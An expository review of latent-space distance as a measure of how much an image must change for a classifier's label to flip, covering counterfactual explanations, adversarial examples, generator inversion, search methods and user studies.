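# Latent-space distance as a measure of how much an image must change to alter a classifier's label

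## Classifiers, generators and the question of how far an image must change

Latent-space distance measures how different two images are by comparing the short lists of numbers that an image-generating network can turn into those images, rather than comparing their pixels. Researchers use it to measure how much an image must change before a classifier gives it a different label.

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes in an image and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Its input is a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue values of every pixel, so every possible image of that size is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The network computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. This rule divides the space into regions, and the decision boundary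 is the set of points where the label changes.

The smallest change that alters an image's label leads to the nearest point across the classifier's decision boundary. That point shows what the label depended on, without anyone having to interpret millions of network weights. If the smallest change that turns "cat" into "dog" lengthens the animal's snout and leaves the carpet alone, the label depended on the snout. If the smallest change replaces the carpet with grass, the classifier has been relying on the background.

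### Wachter's objective

The usual mathematical form of the question comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They had loans and data-protection law in mind, not pictures. An applicant whom a bank refuses at an income of £30,000 might learn that £45,000 would have been enough. They call such a statement a counterfactual explanation, and to find one they solve

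min over x′, max over λ:  λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ the changed one, f the model and y′ the desired output. The squared term is the classification loss, which is zero when the model outputs y′. The term d is the distance from the original. In practice one minimises the sum for some value of the weight λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. Later methods often use a different classification loss or a fixed λ, but they still minimise the sum of a classification loss and a distance.

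The formula doesn't specify the distance d, and the answer depends on which d is chosen. Wachter and her co-authors showed this with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average (GPA), their score on the LSAT entrance exam and their race. For one student the network predicted a result slightly above average, and they asked what would have to be different for the prediction to be exactly average.

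| Distance d | GPA | LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| (the student's real data) | 3.1 | 39.0 |
| Squared Euclidean distance on the raw numbers | 1.5 | 38.4 |
| The same, with each variable scaled by its spread | 3.0 | 34.0 |
| Sum of absolute differences, each scaled by the variable's spread | 3.1 | 34.0 |

The student, the network and the question are the same in every row. On the raw numbers, one point of GPA counts as much as one point of LSAT although GPA has a far narrower range, so the nearest answer changes the GPA. For another student, this distance produced an impossible GPA of −1.6. Such explanations are useful for detecting that a network's predictions depend on race, as this network's did. When race could take only its two recorded values, the nearest answer for each student coded as Black also changed the student's race, under all three distances.

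### What goes wrong with pixels

For images, the obvious candidate for d is the L2, or Euclidean, distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. However, this distance can differ greatly between two changes that people would barely notice. Suppose a greyscale image 32 pixels square is black (0) on its left half and white (1) on its right. Moving the edge one pixel to the left changes a column of 32 pixels from 0 to 1, so the distance is √32, or about 5.7, though hardly anyone would notice the shift. Changing each of the original image's 1,024 pixels by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, produces an invisible speckle and a distance of √1024 × 1/255, or about 0.13. The shifted image is therefore about 45 times as far from the original as the speckled one.

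In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed every value in a photograph by the smallest 8-bit step, and GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, gave the photograph a different label. Their explanation starts with a linear score, which is a weighted sum of n pixel values whose weights have average magnitude m. Changing each pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the score increases it by εmn, but the L2 length of the change is only ε√n. With many pixels, the score can therefore change a lot while the distance stays tiny. Deep networks are not linear, but they argued that such networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work.

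The toy case also agrees with what people report. Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, showed 30 participants pairs of photographs and asked whether the two were the same, after warning them that some pairs might contain a shift. Participants answered "same" 80.7% of the time when one picture was a crop taken a single pixel over, and 93.3% of the time when the pictures were identical. On a standard set of comparisons, a one-pixel shift reversed pixel distance's ranking of which of two distorted images was closer to a reference in about 12% of cases at 64 by 64 pixels, and in under 4% at 256 by 256.

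Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether images with a small pixel distance between them can look different. They altered 32-by-32 photographs to fool a classifier, making two sets in which every image lay at an L2 distance of exactly 6 from its original. One set started from distortions that preserved local structure, the other from distortions that damaged it. People named the object correctly in 89% of cases for the first set, 57% for the second and 93% for the untouched photographs. Slightly rotated or shifted photographs that still looked like the originals lay at distances of 15.83 or more. A small pixel distance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

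The newest evidence supports the same conclusion. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, selected pairs with equal pixel error from a public collection of distorted photographs with human quality scores. Pixel error predicted which picture people preferred in 51.1% of cases, which is about chance. In one photograph, for example, heavy compression and colour noise produced nearly the same pixel error, but the mean quality score was 1.66 with compression and 4.47 with noise.

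Pixel-level measures remain in use. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) counts an altered scan as a success only if its distance from the original stays below a threshold, and reports results under several distances. One is LPIPS, a perceptual metric that compares features of a trained vision network and matches human judgment better than raw pixel comparisons do. But the method searches for the closest reference image using L2, which performed slightly better.

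### Adversarial examples and counterfactual images

Using pixel L2 distance in Wachter's formula on a photograph would likely produce speckle. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had already done something very similar in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change r, measured by L2 length, that makes the classifier give x + r a chosen label while keeping all pixel values in their legal range. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1.0 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its length.

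Szegedy and his co-authors named these images adversarial examples. An adversarial example is a changed image that receives a different label although a person sees no change that would justify it. A counterfactual image is also a changed image with a different label, but it is meant to explain the classifier's decision, so a person has to be able to see and understand what changed. The same equation can produce both, and Wachter and colleagues called the adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that an adversarial image often meets two standard requirements for counterfactuals, validity (the label changes as intended) and proximity (the image stays close to the original).

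Speckle is the smallest change in pixels, and it shows that the classifier's boundary passes very near to ordinary photographs. But it doesn't show whether the snout or the carpet mattered, and it looks much the same to a person whatever the picture shows. Wachter and colleagues also suggested that adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so it is at least as important that x′ be a possible picture as that it be close to x. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) adds a similar condition to boundary distance, because crossing a nearby boundary may lead to a region where the target class has little support in the data.

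### Generators and latent codes

A generator can restrict the search to plausible images. It is a trained network g that turns a latent code z, a short vector of numbers, into an image g(z). An early generator for product photographs, for example, turned 100 numbers into 12,288 pixel values. The space of all latent codes is the latent space. During training, the codes usually come from a simple probability distribution called the prior, most often a standard Gaussian. The set of images the generator can produce is the image manifold, which researchers use as a stand-in for the set of realistic images.

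Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, review three families of generator that appear in this work.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that code. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises codes that deviate from the prior distribution. After training, the decoder serves as the generator.

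A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. StyleGAN, the GAN used in many later experiments, has several latent spaces. Its input space Z contains Gaussian vectors, typically of 512 numbers. A small mapping network converts each of these into a vector in an intermediate space W, which controls every layer of the network that produces the image. In the extended space W+, each layer can receive a different vector. This allows a closer match to a given photograph, but it also allows combinations of vectors that never occurred in training. Latent distance in StyleGAN can be measured in any of these spaces, and a distance of 5 in one is not equivalent to a distance of 5 in another.

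A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until an image remains. In the basic version, the noise has as many numbers as the image, so there is no compact code. Latent diffusion models denoise in the smaller space of an autoencoder, and some designs add a separate encoder that produces a compact code.

### Measuring the change in the latent space

The proposal is to move Wachter's distance from the pixels to the codes. One first finds a latent code z₀ whose generated image reproduces the original, then looks for a code z that solves

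min over z:  ‖z − z₀‖² + λ ℓ(f(g(z)), y′)

where ℓ is a classification loss. The distance term is the squared L2 distance between the codes, that is, the sum of the squared differences between their entries. If each of 100 entries moves by 0.1, the squared distance is 1. The counterfactual image is g(z), and ‖z − z₀‖² is the answer to the question of how far the image had to change.

There are two reasons to expect latent-space distance to work better than pixel distance. A generator trained on realistic pictures should have no nearby code for "the same cat plus carefully designed speckle", which would rule out the smallest adversarial changes. And because each entry of the code influences many pixels together, moving an edge or turning a head may take only a small step, however many pixels it alters. Neither reason is a guarantee. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under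 Model Changes* (2026), for example, keeps its counterfactuals close to the original by minimising distance in a latent space. But Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, argue that latent-space methods inherit the ambiguity of Wachter's formula, since the choice of distance still determines whether the result is meaningful or adversarial.

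The assumption that latent distance tracks visible difference goes back at least to Zhu, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Visual Manipulation on the Natural Image Manifold*. They were building a photo editor. A user would draw a black stroke on a red shoe, say, and the program would look for a latent code whose image matched the stroke without departing too far from the shoe. To express "too far" they needed a function S for the perceptual similarity of two generated images, and they approximated it as

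S(g(z₁), g(z₂)) ≈ ‖z₁ − z₂‖²

This choice makes the straight line between two codes the best path for morphing one image into the other, which made the editor simple and fast.

The evidence for the approximation was a figure. In one panel, each row showed a generated shirt followed by similar-looking variants made by adding Gaussian noise to its code. Another panel showed smooth transitions between pairs of shirts. From examples like these, Zhu and his co-authors concluded that latent distance "often corresponds to a perceptually meaningful visual similarity". No one compared latent distances with human judgments of similarity. A small study with human raters measured realism instead. Raters judged 91.5% of real photographs realistic, 14.3% of the raw GAN images, and up to 48.7% of the photographs edited with the paper's method. The generators also produced only small images, 64 by 64 pixels,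 mostly of a single kind of product.

For a photo editor, this was probably enough. The distance term only had to discourage large jumps, and a user who disliked the result could draw another stroke. An explanation of a classifier depends much more on this term, because the claim is that no smaller change would have altered the label, and the latent distance defines "smaller". This raises two questions about the measure. Can a person learn how the classifier decides from the image given by the nearest latent code with a different label? Do images that are close in latent space look similar to people?

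## Finding the latent code of the original image

A generated image comes with the latent code that produced it, but a photograph doesn't. Inversion is the search for a code z₀ whose image g(z₀) looks like a given photograph x. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image Inversion*, define it as solving

min over z:  L(g(z), x)

where L measures the difference between two images, for example by pixel distance or by a perceptual metric such as LPIPS. Latent distance therefore still depends on an image distance, because L determines where the measurement starts.

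### Optimisation, encoders and hybrids

Optimisation searches for the code directly. It starts from a random code, generates its image, computes L, and adjusts the code by gradient descent until the match stops improving. Creswell and Bharath (2018) did this with trained GANs in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, and used the remaining loss to measure what each GAN could model. The method is slow because every image needs its own search, and the search can get stuck at a mediocre code that no small step improves.

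A trained encoder finds a code in a single pass. Training pairs are easy to make, since one can draw codes from the prior and generate their images. In *Inverse mapping of face GANs* (2020), an encoder trained on generated faces recovered codes nearly identical to the true ones, about a thousand times faster than gradient descent. Photographs are harder to encode because there may be no code from which the generator can reproduce them exactly.

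Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained an encoder on both kinds of image. They call it an inverter, I, and they trained it separately from the generator by solving

min over I:  E‖g(I(x)) − x‖ + λ E‖z − I(g(z))‖

where E is an average, over real images x in the first term and over codes z from the prior in the second. The first term encodes a real image, regenerates it and penalises any difference from the original. The second generates an image from a random code and penalises the inverter for returning a different code. For images, both norms are L2 and λ is 1. Without the second term, the inverter could place photographs at codes far from the prior, where the generator has had no training. Without the first, it would never see a photograph. The codes had 64 numbers for handwritten digits and 128 for small pictures of churches and towers. I(x)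 then served as the starting point of a search for the nearest code with a different label.

A hybrid method starts optimisation from an encoder's output. Chai, Zhu and colleagues measured the benefit on portraits with StyleGAN2 in *Ensembling with Deep Generative Views* (2021). The encoder alone left an average LPIPS distance of 0.443 between photograph and reconstruction. Fifty optimisation steps reduced it to 0.252, and 500 steps, which took 30 to 45 seconds per image, reduced it to 0.152. Hybrids are still used for unusual images. *Localized Latent Editing for Dose-Response Modeling in Botulinum Toxin Injection Planning* (2026) adds 30 gradient steps after the encoder, because the encoder was trained mostly on healthy faces and reproduced severe facial asymmetry poorly.

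On faces, the best encoders now give a closer match than optimisation, which used to give the closest. *MambaStyle* (Lopez, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve encoder-based methods with PTI, an optimisation method that also adjusts the generator's weights for each image. PTI took 124 seconds per portrait and left an LPIPS distance of 0.085, while the two best encoders left 0.019 and 0.025 and each took less than a tenth of a second. PTI also gives every photograph a slightly different generator, so latent distances may not be comparable between photographs.

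### Reconstruction error

Usually g(z₀) is not quite x, and the classifier may label the two differently. In tests by Chai and her co-authors on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, a classifier labelled 95.04% of the test images correctly but only 84.68% of their GAN reconstructions. More than one image in ten therefore lost its correct label from reconstruction alone. The drop was much smaller for portraits, where a classifier for "smiling" went from 93.6% on the photographs to 93.4% on the reconstructions, or 92.2% with the encoder alone. Even there, some labels may have changed from right to wrong while others changed from wrong to right, leaving the accuracy similar.

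Inversion can make the measured distance meaningless if it changes the image's label. Zhao and colleagues look for the code nearest to z₀ = I(x) whose image gets a different label from x. If the reconstruction g(z₀) already has a different label, that code is z₀ itself, at a distance of zero, so the photograph appears to need no change even though inversion has changed it. Comparing labels with the reconstruction instead removes the false zero, but the result then describes the reconstruction rather than the photograph. In both versions, ‖z − z₀‖ leaves out the change from x to g(z₀). Excluding images whose label changes on inversion helps, but it biases the sample towards pictures the generator handles well.

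Inversion sometimes loses whole objects. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, used a segmentation network to assign each pixel in 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images to one of 336 object classes. A generator trained on churches produced too few people, cars and fences. To find such gaps in individual photographs, the researchers inverted only the later layers of the generator. Those layers can produce every image that the full generator can, and more, so the full generator cannot produce any object that they cannot. In the reconstructions, large human figures were missing entirely rather than blurred or distorted.

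An explanation can fail completely if the reconstruction omits the feature that determined the label. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "church" because of the wedding party at the door. If the reconstruction has no wedding party, no latent step can remove it, and the search will return some other change. Chai and colleagues found that text, large headwear and objects other than faces were hardest to reconstruct in portraits. Their car generator did not preserve the make and model, so they classified cars into three broad types instead of the dataset's 196 classes.

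Inversion can also remove an adversarial perturbation. When Chai and her co-authors inverted portraits that an attack had altered to fool the classifier, the classifier regained much of its lost accuracy on the reconstructions. This supports the idea that a generator excludes adversarial speckle. But when inversion corrects the label, the latent measurement starts on the other side of the decision boundary from the image it is supposed to describe.

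### One image, many codes

Even when a code reconstructs an image perfectly, other codes can produce the same image, so the latent distance between an image and itself may not be zero, as it should be. For example, Progressive GAN (PGAN), a predecessor of StyleGAN, rescales every code to a fixed length before using it, so z and 2z produce exactly the same picture.

Wen, Benitez-Quiroz and colleagues (2021), in *Diamond in the rough*, found a much less trivial case. They drew a random code z₀ of 512 numbers and generated a face X from it, using a PGAN trained on celebrity portraits. They then tried to recover a code from the face alone. From 1,000 random codes they chose the one whose image was closest to X in the features of the GAN's discriminator, and from there they minimised

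‖X − g(z₁)‖₁ + 2 ‖D(X) − D(g(z₁))‖₁ + | ‖z₁‖ − √512 |

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences and D(·) is the discriminator features. The last term keeps the code's length close to √512, or about 22.6, as it is for nearly all Gaussian codes of 512 numbers. Keeping the length near this value also means that simple rescaling can't explain much of the result.

The recovered faces were nearly identical to the originals, but their codes lay on average 25 away from the original codes. Two unrelated codes from this prior are typically √1024, or 32, apart, so two codes for what looked like the same face were more than three quarters as far apart as the codes of two random faces. When Wen and his co-authors moved the original codes by the same distance in random directions, the resulting faces were dramatically different. They showed both results in pictures without collecting similarity ratings,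 but the contrast is large.

A latent distance of 25 can thus mean almost no visible change or a different person. Suppose one portrait reaches the decision boundary at a distance of 8 and another at 12. If inversion could have placed the first portrait's starting code 25 away from where it did, the difference of 4 may come from the inversion rather than from the classifier being less certain about the first portrait. An encoder hides this problem because it always returns the same code for the same image, so each image is at distance zero from itself. The problem remains because the search for a counterfactual image moves through codes that never pass through the encoder, and a distant one may still generate nearly the same picture.

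Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On Attribution of Deepfakes*, had the same problem when they tried to identify which GAN had produced a face. In 18,000 reconstructions of 6,000 generated images, the search never ended closer to the true code than it had started, even though the images came to match. The average difference between the search's code and the true code rose from 1.99 to 13.00, probably in part because the optimised codes had larger entries than codes drawn from the prior.

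In *Precise Recovery of Latent Vectors from Generative Adversarial Networks*, however, Lipton and Tripathi (2017) recovered the true code in all 1,000 trials after 100,000 updates. They used DCGAN, a small early generator whose codes have 100 entries between −1 and 1. Whenever an entry left that range during optimisation, they replaced it with a random value inside it. They also inverted a single unseen image 1,000 times and recovered practically the same code each time.

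The size of the generator and the length of the search probably explain much of the disagreement. Bau and colleagues report that a 15-layer PGAN is much harder to invert well than a 5-layer DCGAN. But inversion can fail with a small generator too. Zhang and colleagues tried a DCGAN trained on handwritten digits and recovered none of the true codes in 1,000 attempts, even when they started very close to them. They used only 500 steps, though by then the images matched almost perfectly. A longer search might have helped, and it might also have brought Wen's codes closer together. In practice, people stop searching when the image looks right, and the code can still be far from the original at that point.

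### Choosing a latent space

The choice of latent space affects how well a code reproduces a photograph and how easily one can then edit it. These aims often conflict because the codes that match a photograph most closely are often unlike any seen in training, and changing them tends to give poor results.

| Latent space | Numbers per image | Match to photographs | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN's Z | 512 | Weak | Attributes are entangled |
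| StyleGAN's W | 512 | Limited | Easier than in Z |
| StyleGAN's W+ | Up to 9,216 | Better, but loses fine detail | Good |
| W+ plus feature maps | Many more | Very close | Hard without an additional network |
| Autoencoder bottleneck | Often over 100,000 | Close, except for small text and faces | Usually done with a diffusion model |
| Diffusion noise | At least as many as the model's input | Approximate to exact | Depends on the inversion method |

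The StyleGAN latent space W+ is a common compromise. *Semantic and Geometric Unfolding of StyleGAN Latent Space* (Shukor, Yao and colleagues, 2021) uses it to edit real faces, representing each face as 18 vectors of 512 numbers. *Geometry Preserving Loss Functions Promote Improved Adaptation of Blackbox Generative Model* (2026) uses W+ because it reconstructs inverted images better. *Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets* (2025) compares encoders for several StyleGAN spaces and finds that W+ gives the cleanest swaps of attributes such as glasses, but slightly lower reconstruction quality.

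Adding feature maps, the intermediate outputs of the generator's layers, can recover the lost detail. In the comparison by Lopez and colleagues, a standard W+ encoder left an LPIPS distance of 0.161, against 0.019 for the best method with feature maps. But a distance computed only on the W+ code leaves out any change in the feature maps, which now contain much of the detail.

Autoencoders avoid the search because their encoder computes the latent code directly. *VTBench* (2025) finds that the continuous autoencoders in the image generators Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 reproduce patterns and textures closely, while many that compress images into discrete symbols blur lines and break shapes. *TokBench* (2025) shows that autoencoders still damage small text and faces, and that the usual error measures don't reflect this damage.

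Newer models do better when the code is large enough. *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) compares several compression rates using a score for how well software can read the text in a reconstructed document, where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.92 with one number in the code for every 12 pixel values, and 0.71 with one for every 24. At the lower compression rate, a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image needs a code of 262,144 numbers. A code this large may bring back the problem that latent codes were meant to solve, since an autoencoder that reproduces every fine detail can probably reproduce adversarial speckle too.

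For diffusion models, the standard method is DDIM inversion, which runs a deterministic version of the denoising process backwards from the image to noise. *ResetEdit* (2026) reports that it works well without a text prompt but produces large errors under classifier-free guidance, a common technique for making images follow a prompt more closely. *DeepInv* (2026) reduces the error with a trained inversion network. *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* (2026) shows that any remaining error can carry over into the edited image.

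Diffusion models also have a conflict between fidelity and editing. The recovered noise should reproduce the photograph, but it should also look like the Gaussian noise the model was trained on, or edits and interpolations will be worse. *SSI-DM* (2026) makes the noise more Gaussian by skipping the part of the inversion process closest to the clean image. Skipping too little leaves visible artefacts in the reconstructions, while skipping too much makes them less faithful to the original.

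Storing more information makes exact reconstruction possible. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses edit-friendly DDPM inversion, which saves the noise needed at every denoising step. Because the reconstruction is exact, inversion doesn't change the label. The method then edits a separate representation of the image taken from a vision model, while the saved noise preserves whatever that representation doesn't determine, such as pose, layout and texture. A distance measured on the representation would therefore cover only part of the image's content. According to *ResetEdit*, DDPM inversion also makes edits worse. *ResetEdit* instead recovers the true starting noise with negligible error, but it has to prepare for this when the image is generated, so it can't be used on an ordinary photograph.

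## Searching for the nearest latent code that changes the label

Inversion supplies the starting code z₀. The next task is to find the closest code whose image gets a different label, and researchers write this task in two forms. The constrained form makes the new label a requirement:

min over z:  ‖z − z₀‖²  subject to  f(g(z)) = y′

Only codes whose images get the label y′ count, and the best of them is the one nearest to z₀. Some methods accept any label other than the original one. The penalised form is the version of Wachter's formula given earlier:

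min over z:  ‖z − z₀‖² + λ ℓ(f(g(z)), y′)

The penalised form allows a code with the wrong label but adds a penalty weighted by λ. The constrained form defines the quantity people want to report, the distance to the nearest label change. But a label jumps from one value to another, so gradient descent cannot use it directly. The penalised form has a usable slope, and most programs minimise it or something close to it, though the two forms can have different solutions.

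### A worked example

Suppose a code has only two numbers, the original code is (0, 0), and the classifier's score for the image generated from (z₁, z₂) is 3z₁ + 4z₂ − 10. The score is −10 at the original code, and the label flips when it reaches zero.

The boundary is the straight line 3z₁ + 4z₂ = 10, and the shortest path to it is perpendicular, in the direction (3, 4). Moving a distance t in that direction raises the score by 5t, so the score reaches zero at t = 2. The nearest code is (1.2, 1.6), with a latent distance of 2 and a squared distance of 4. The constrained form gives this code whether or not the distance is squared, because the same code minimizes both.

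The penalised form also needs a loss. The hinge loss is the amount by which the score falls short of zero, and it is zero once the label has flipped. At a distance t of up to 2 in the best direction, the total cost is

- with the squared distance: t² + λ(10 − 5t)
- with the unsquared distance: t + λ(10 − 5t)

The squared version is lowest at t = 2.5λ. With λ = 0.4, this gives the code (0.6, 0.8), where the score is still −5 and the label hasn't changed. The answer reaches the boundary when λ is 0.8 and stays there for any larger λ. In the unsquared version, each unit of distance adds 1 to the distance term and takes 5λ off the penalty, so the answer is the starting code when λ is below 0.2 and the boundary when λ is above 0.2. Squaring the distance changes the penalised answer but not the constrained one. If λ is too small, the squared version returns a partly changed image and the unsquared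 version returns the original.

Many methods use cross-entropy instead of the hinge loss. For two labels, it equals log(1 + e^−score). This keeps falling as the score rises and never reaches zero, so a large λ moves the answer past the boundary. With the boundary still at 2 and λ = 10, the squared penalty gives a distance of 2.44 and the unsquared penalty gives 2.78.

Some real methods have geometry this simple because their classifier is linear in the latent space. *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)* (2024) builds such a classifier into the autoencoder and crosses the boundary along the perpendicular path, as in the example. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) trains a linear approximation of an existing classifier and calculates the step directly, but that step reverses the sign of the score instead of bringing it to zero. In the example, it would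 change the score from −10 to +10 and move the latent code by at least 4, twice the minimum distance needed to reach the boundary.

### Sampling in growing shells

For most classifiers there is no formula for the nearest code, so one has to search. Zhao and colleagues start from the constrained form, with an unsquared distance and any different label, and search by random sampling:

1. Encode the image x with the inverter to get the starting code, and set the radius r to 0.
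2. Draw N random codes whose distance from the starting code is between r and r + Δr.
3. Generate an image from each code and ask the classifier for its label.
4. If every label is the same as the original image's, increase r by Δr and return to step 2.
5. Otherwise, return the closest of the codes that changed the label.

The image experiments used N = 5,000 samples per shell and a shell width of Δr = 0.01. If the first label change occurs at a distance of 1.5, the search has covered 150 shells and generated 750,000 images.

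Their faster variant, hybrid shrinking search, starts by sampling codes from a wide range of distances. If any of them changes the label, the closest one that does sets the new upper limit, and the lower limit returns to zero. If none does, the lower limit moves halfway towards the upper one. When the two limits are less than Δr apart, a second phase samples thin shells just inside the best distance so far, moving inwards after each failure and stopping after a set number of failures in a row. Hybrid shrinking search was about four times as fast as the first method, with similar results.

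Sampling needs only the classifier's labels, so it also works for classifiers without gradients, such as random forests. *Latent-CF* (Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar sampler that Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci built for tabular data.

Sampling rarely tries the best direction. In the 64 dimensions of the handwritten-digit codes, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the shortest path to the boundary. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at a distance of 1. A random step of length r crosses it only if the step's component along that path is at least 1, but that component is typically about r/8. With 5,000 samples per shell, the search would usually find the first label change at a distance of about 2, twice the true minimum. A boundary that curves around the starting code is easier to hit, so the error on real classifiers may be smaller.

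### Gradient search for game-playing agents

Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each entry of the code would alter the objective, takes a step in the direction that most improves the objective, and repeats. This avoids blind sampling but requires both the classifier and the generator to be differentiable.

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, applied this search to neural networks that play Atari games. Such an agent takes in frames of the game and chooses an action, such as "move left", which serves as the label. They asked how little the frame would have to change for the agent to choose a different action. An earlier version, *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019), has the same objective and a smaller user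 study.

The agent first turns the frames into 256 numbers, its internal state, and then turns those into a probability for each action. Olson and his co-authors measured closeness in the latent space of a Wasserstein autoencoder, a type of autoencoder whose training makes its codes as a whole follow a chosen distribution. They hoped that this would leave fewer regions of the space where codes decode to something unrealistic. The autoencoder compresses the internal state into a code of 128 numbers, scaled to length 1. The constrained problem is to minimise the squared distance between this code and a new one, subject to a′ being the agent's most probable action. In practice they minimised

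min over z:  ‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(z, a′))

where π(z, a′) is the probability of action a′ after decoding z. The second term falls as a′ becomes more probable.

This objective has no λ, so the balance between its two terms depends on the scale of the codes and scores. In the worked example, with the score converted to a probability by the standard logistic function, the minimum is almost exactly at the starting code, and the label never changes. The logarithm is nearly flat while the desired label is very improbable, so the distance term dominates. The balance is more favourable for codes of length 1, since the squared distance between two of them can't exceed 4. Even then, the formula doesn't guarantee that the action changes.

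The new code also decodes to an internal state, which gives new action probabilities, and it affects the picture only through these probabilities. The generator combines them with a separate 16-number description of the original frame, from which training has removed information about the action. Two codes that give the same probabilities therefore give the same picture, however far apart they are. The distance between codes measures the change in the agent's internal state more directly than the change in the image.

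### What people learned from the agents' counterfactuals

Olson and his co-authors ran two user studies with the game Space Invaders. None of the participants were experts in machine learning. In the first study, 30 people rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, how real frames looked. Frames from the game averaged 4.97, counterfactual frames 4.00, and frames from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93.

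In the second study, 60 people had to identify which of two agents was flawed. The flawed agent couldn't see its own ship, but it scored about as well as the normal one. Participants watched a video of each agent and gave an answer, then studied 20 explanations, each with the original frame, a changed frame and an image highlighting the differences. Half of the participants saw generated counterfactuals, while the other half saw real frames in which the agent had chosen another action, picked from 25 million by their distance in the agent's internal state.

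| | Generated counterfactuals | Nearest real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flawed agent from the video alone | 57% | 63% |
| Found it after the explanations | 90% | 47% |
| Also named the specific flaw | 60% | 17% |

The drop from 63% to 47% wasn't statistically significant, and participants guessing at random would name the flaw 12.5% of the time. The real frames often differed greatly from the original, with many aliens added or missing, and participants found them confusing. In the generated frames, the flawed agent's ship never moved, which revealed the flaw.

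This is good evidence that people can learn how a network decides from images found by latent search, but weaker evidence for choosing the smallest latent change. An agent has several alternative actions, each with its own counterfactual, and participants saw the one with the *largest* latent change, because the closest one often altered the picture very little or not at all. Participants shown real frames instead saw the one for the action with the nearest frame, so the two groups differed in more than the source of the images. The generator for the flawed agent also had a stronger training setting that made the changes easier to see. Participants also relied heavily on the highlights and on a final chart of their own answers.

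### Methods that put the distance elsewhere or leave it out

Many methods search in a latent space without measuring distance there. The best-known example is REVISE, by Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*. REVISE encodes the original, takes gradient steps in the latent space and stops when the label changes. Its objective is

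min over z:  ℓ(f(g(z)), y′) + λ c(x, g(z))

where c is a distance between the original input and the generated one. For images, this is a distance between pictures, not between codes. The latent space only restricts which pictures the search can reach. One advantage is that c, unlike ‖z − z₀‖, includes any change that inversion introduced. Note that λ here multiplies the distance, so a small λ in REVISE corresponds to a large one in the earlier formulas.

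Latent distance and input distance can change by very different amounts. Joshi and co-authors tested REVISE on records of credit customers. For a linear classifier, raising λ from 0.00001 to 10 increased the average latent distance about 70-fold, from 0.0067 to 0.477, while the average input distance rose only from 3,607.4 to 3,607.5. A likely reason is that most of the input distance was reconstruction error, which hardly depends on the latent step. The data were tables rather than images, but the result shows that penalising input distance doesn't necessarily keep latent distance small.

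They also used REVISE on portraits to compare two hair-colour classifiers. One was trained on a set in which everyone with black hair was male and everyone with blond hair was female. When REVISE changed the hair colour for this classifier, the face's apparent gender changed more often than for the other. A latent search can show what a classifier relies on even when the search objective doesn't include latent distance.

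Latent-CF encodes the image and follows the gradient until the probability of the new label is close to a target, usually 0.5, without using a distance term. The result stays near the original only because the search starts there and stops early. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared it with gradient descent on pixels, using a classifier that distinguishes handwritten fours from nines. Pixel descent changed 96.9% of the pixels and Latent-CF changed 29.7%, partly because an autoencoder rarely alters the black border around a digit. A more complex method with five loss terms changed only 15.5% but took 7.3 seconds per image, compared with 1.4 for Latent-CF. These pixel counts and run times don't show whether the codes were the nearest ones that change the label.

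Dombrowski and colleagues used the same kind of plain descent in 2023. As *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) describes it, each step is

z ← z − η ∇ℓ(f(g(z)), y′)

where η is the step size and ∇ the gradient with respect to z. The paper warns that such steps can lead to codes unlike any in the generator's training, which give unrealistic images, and proposes steps that avoid regions where the generator is uncertain.

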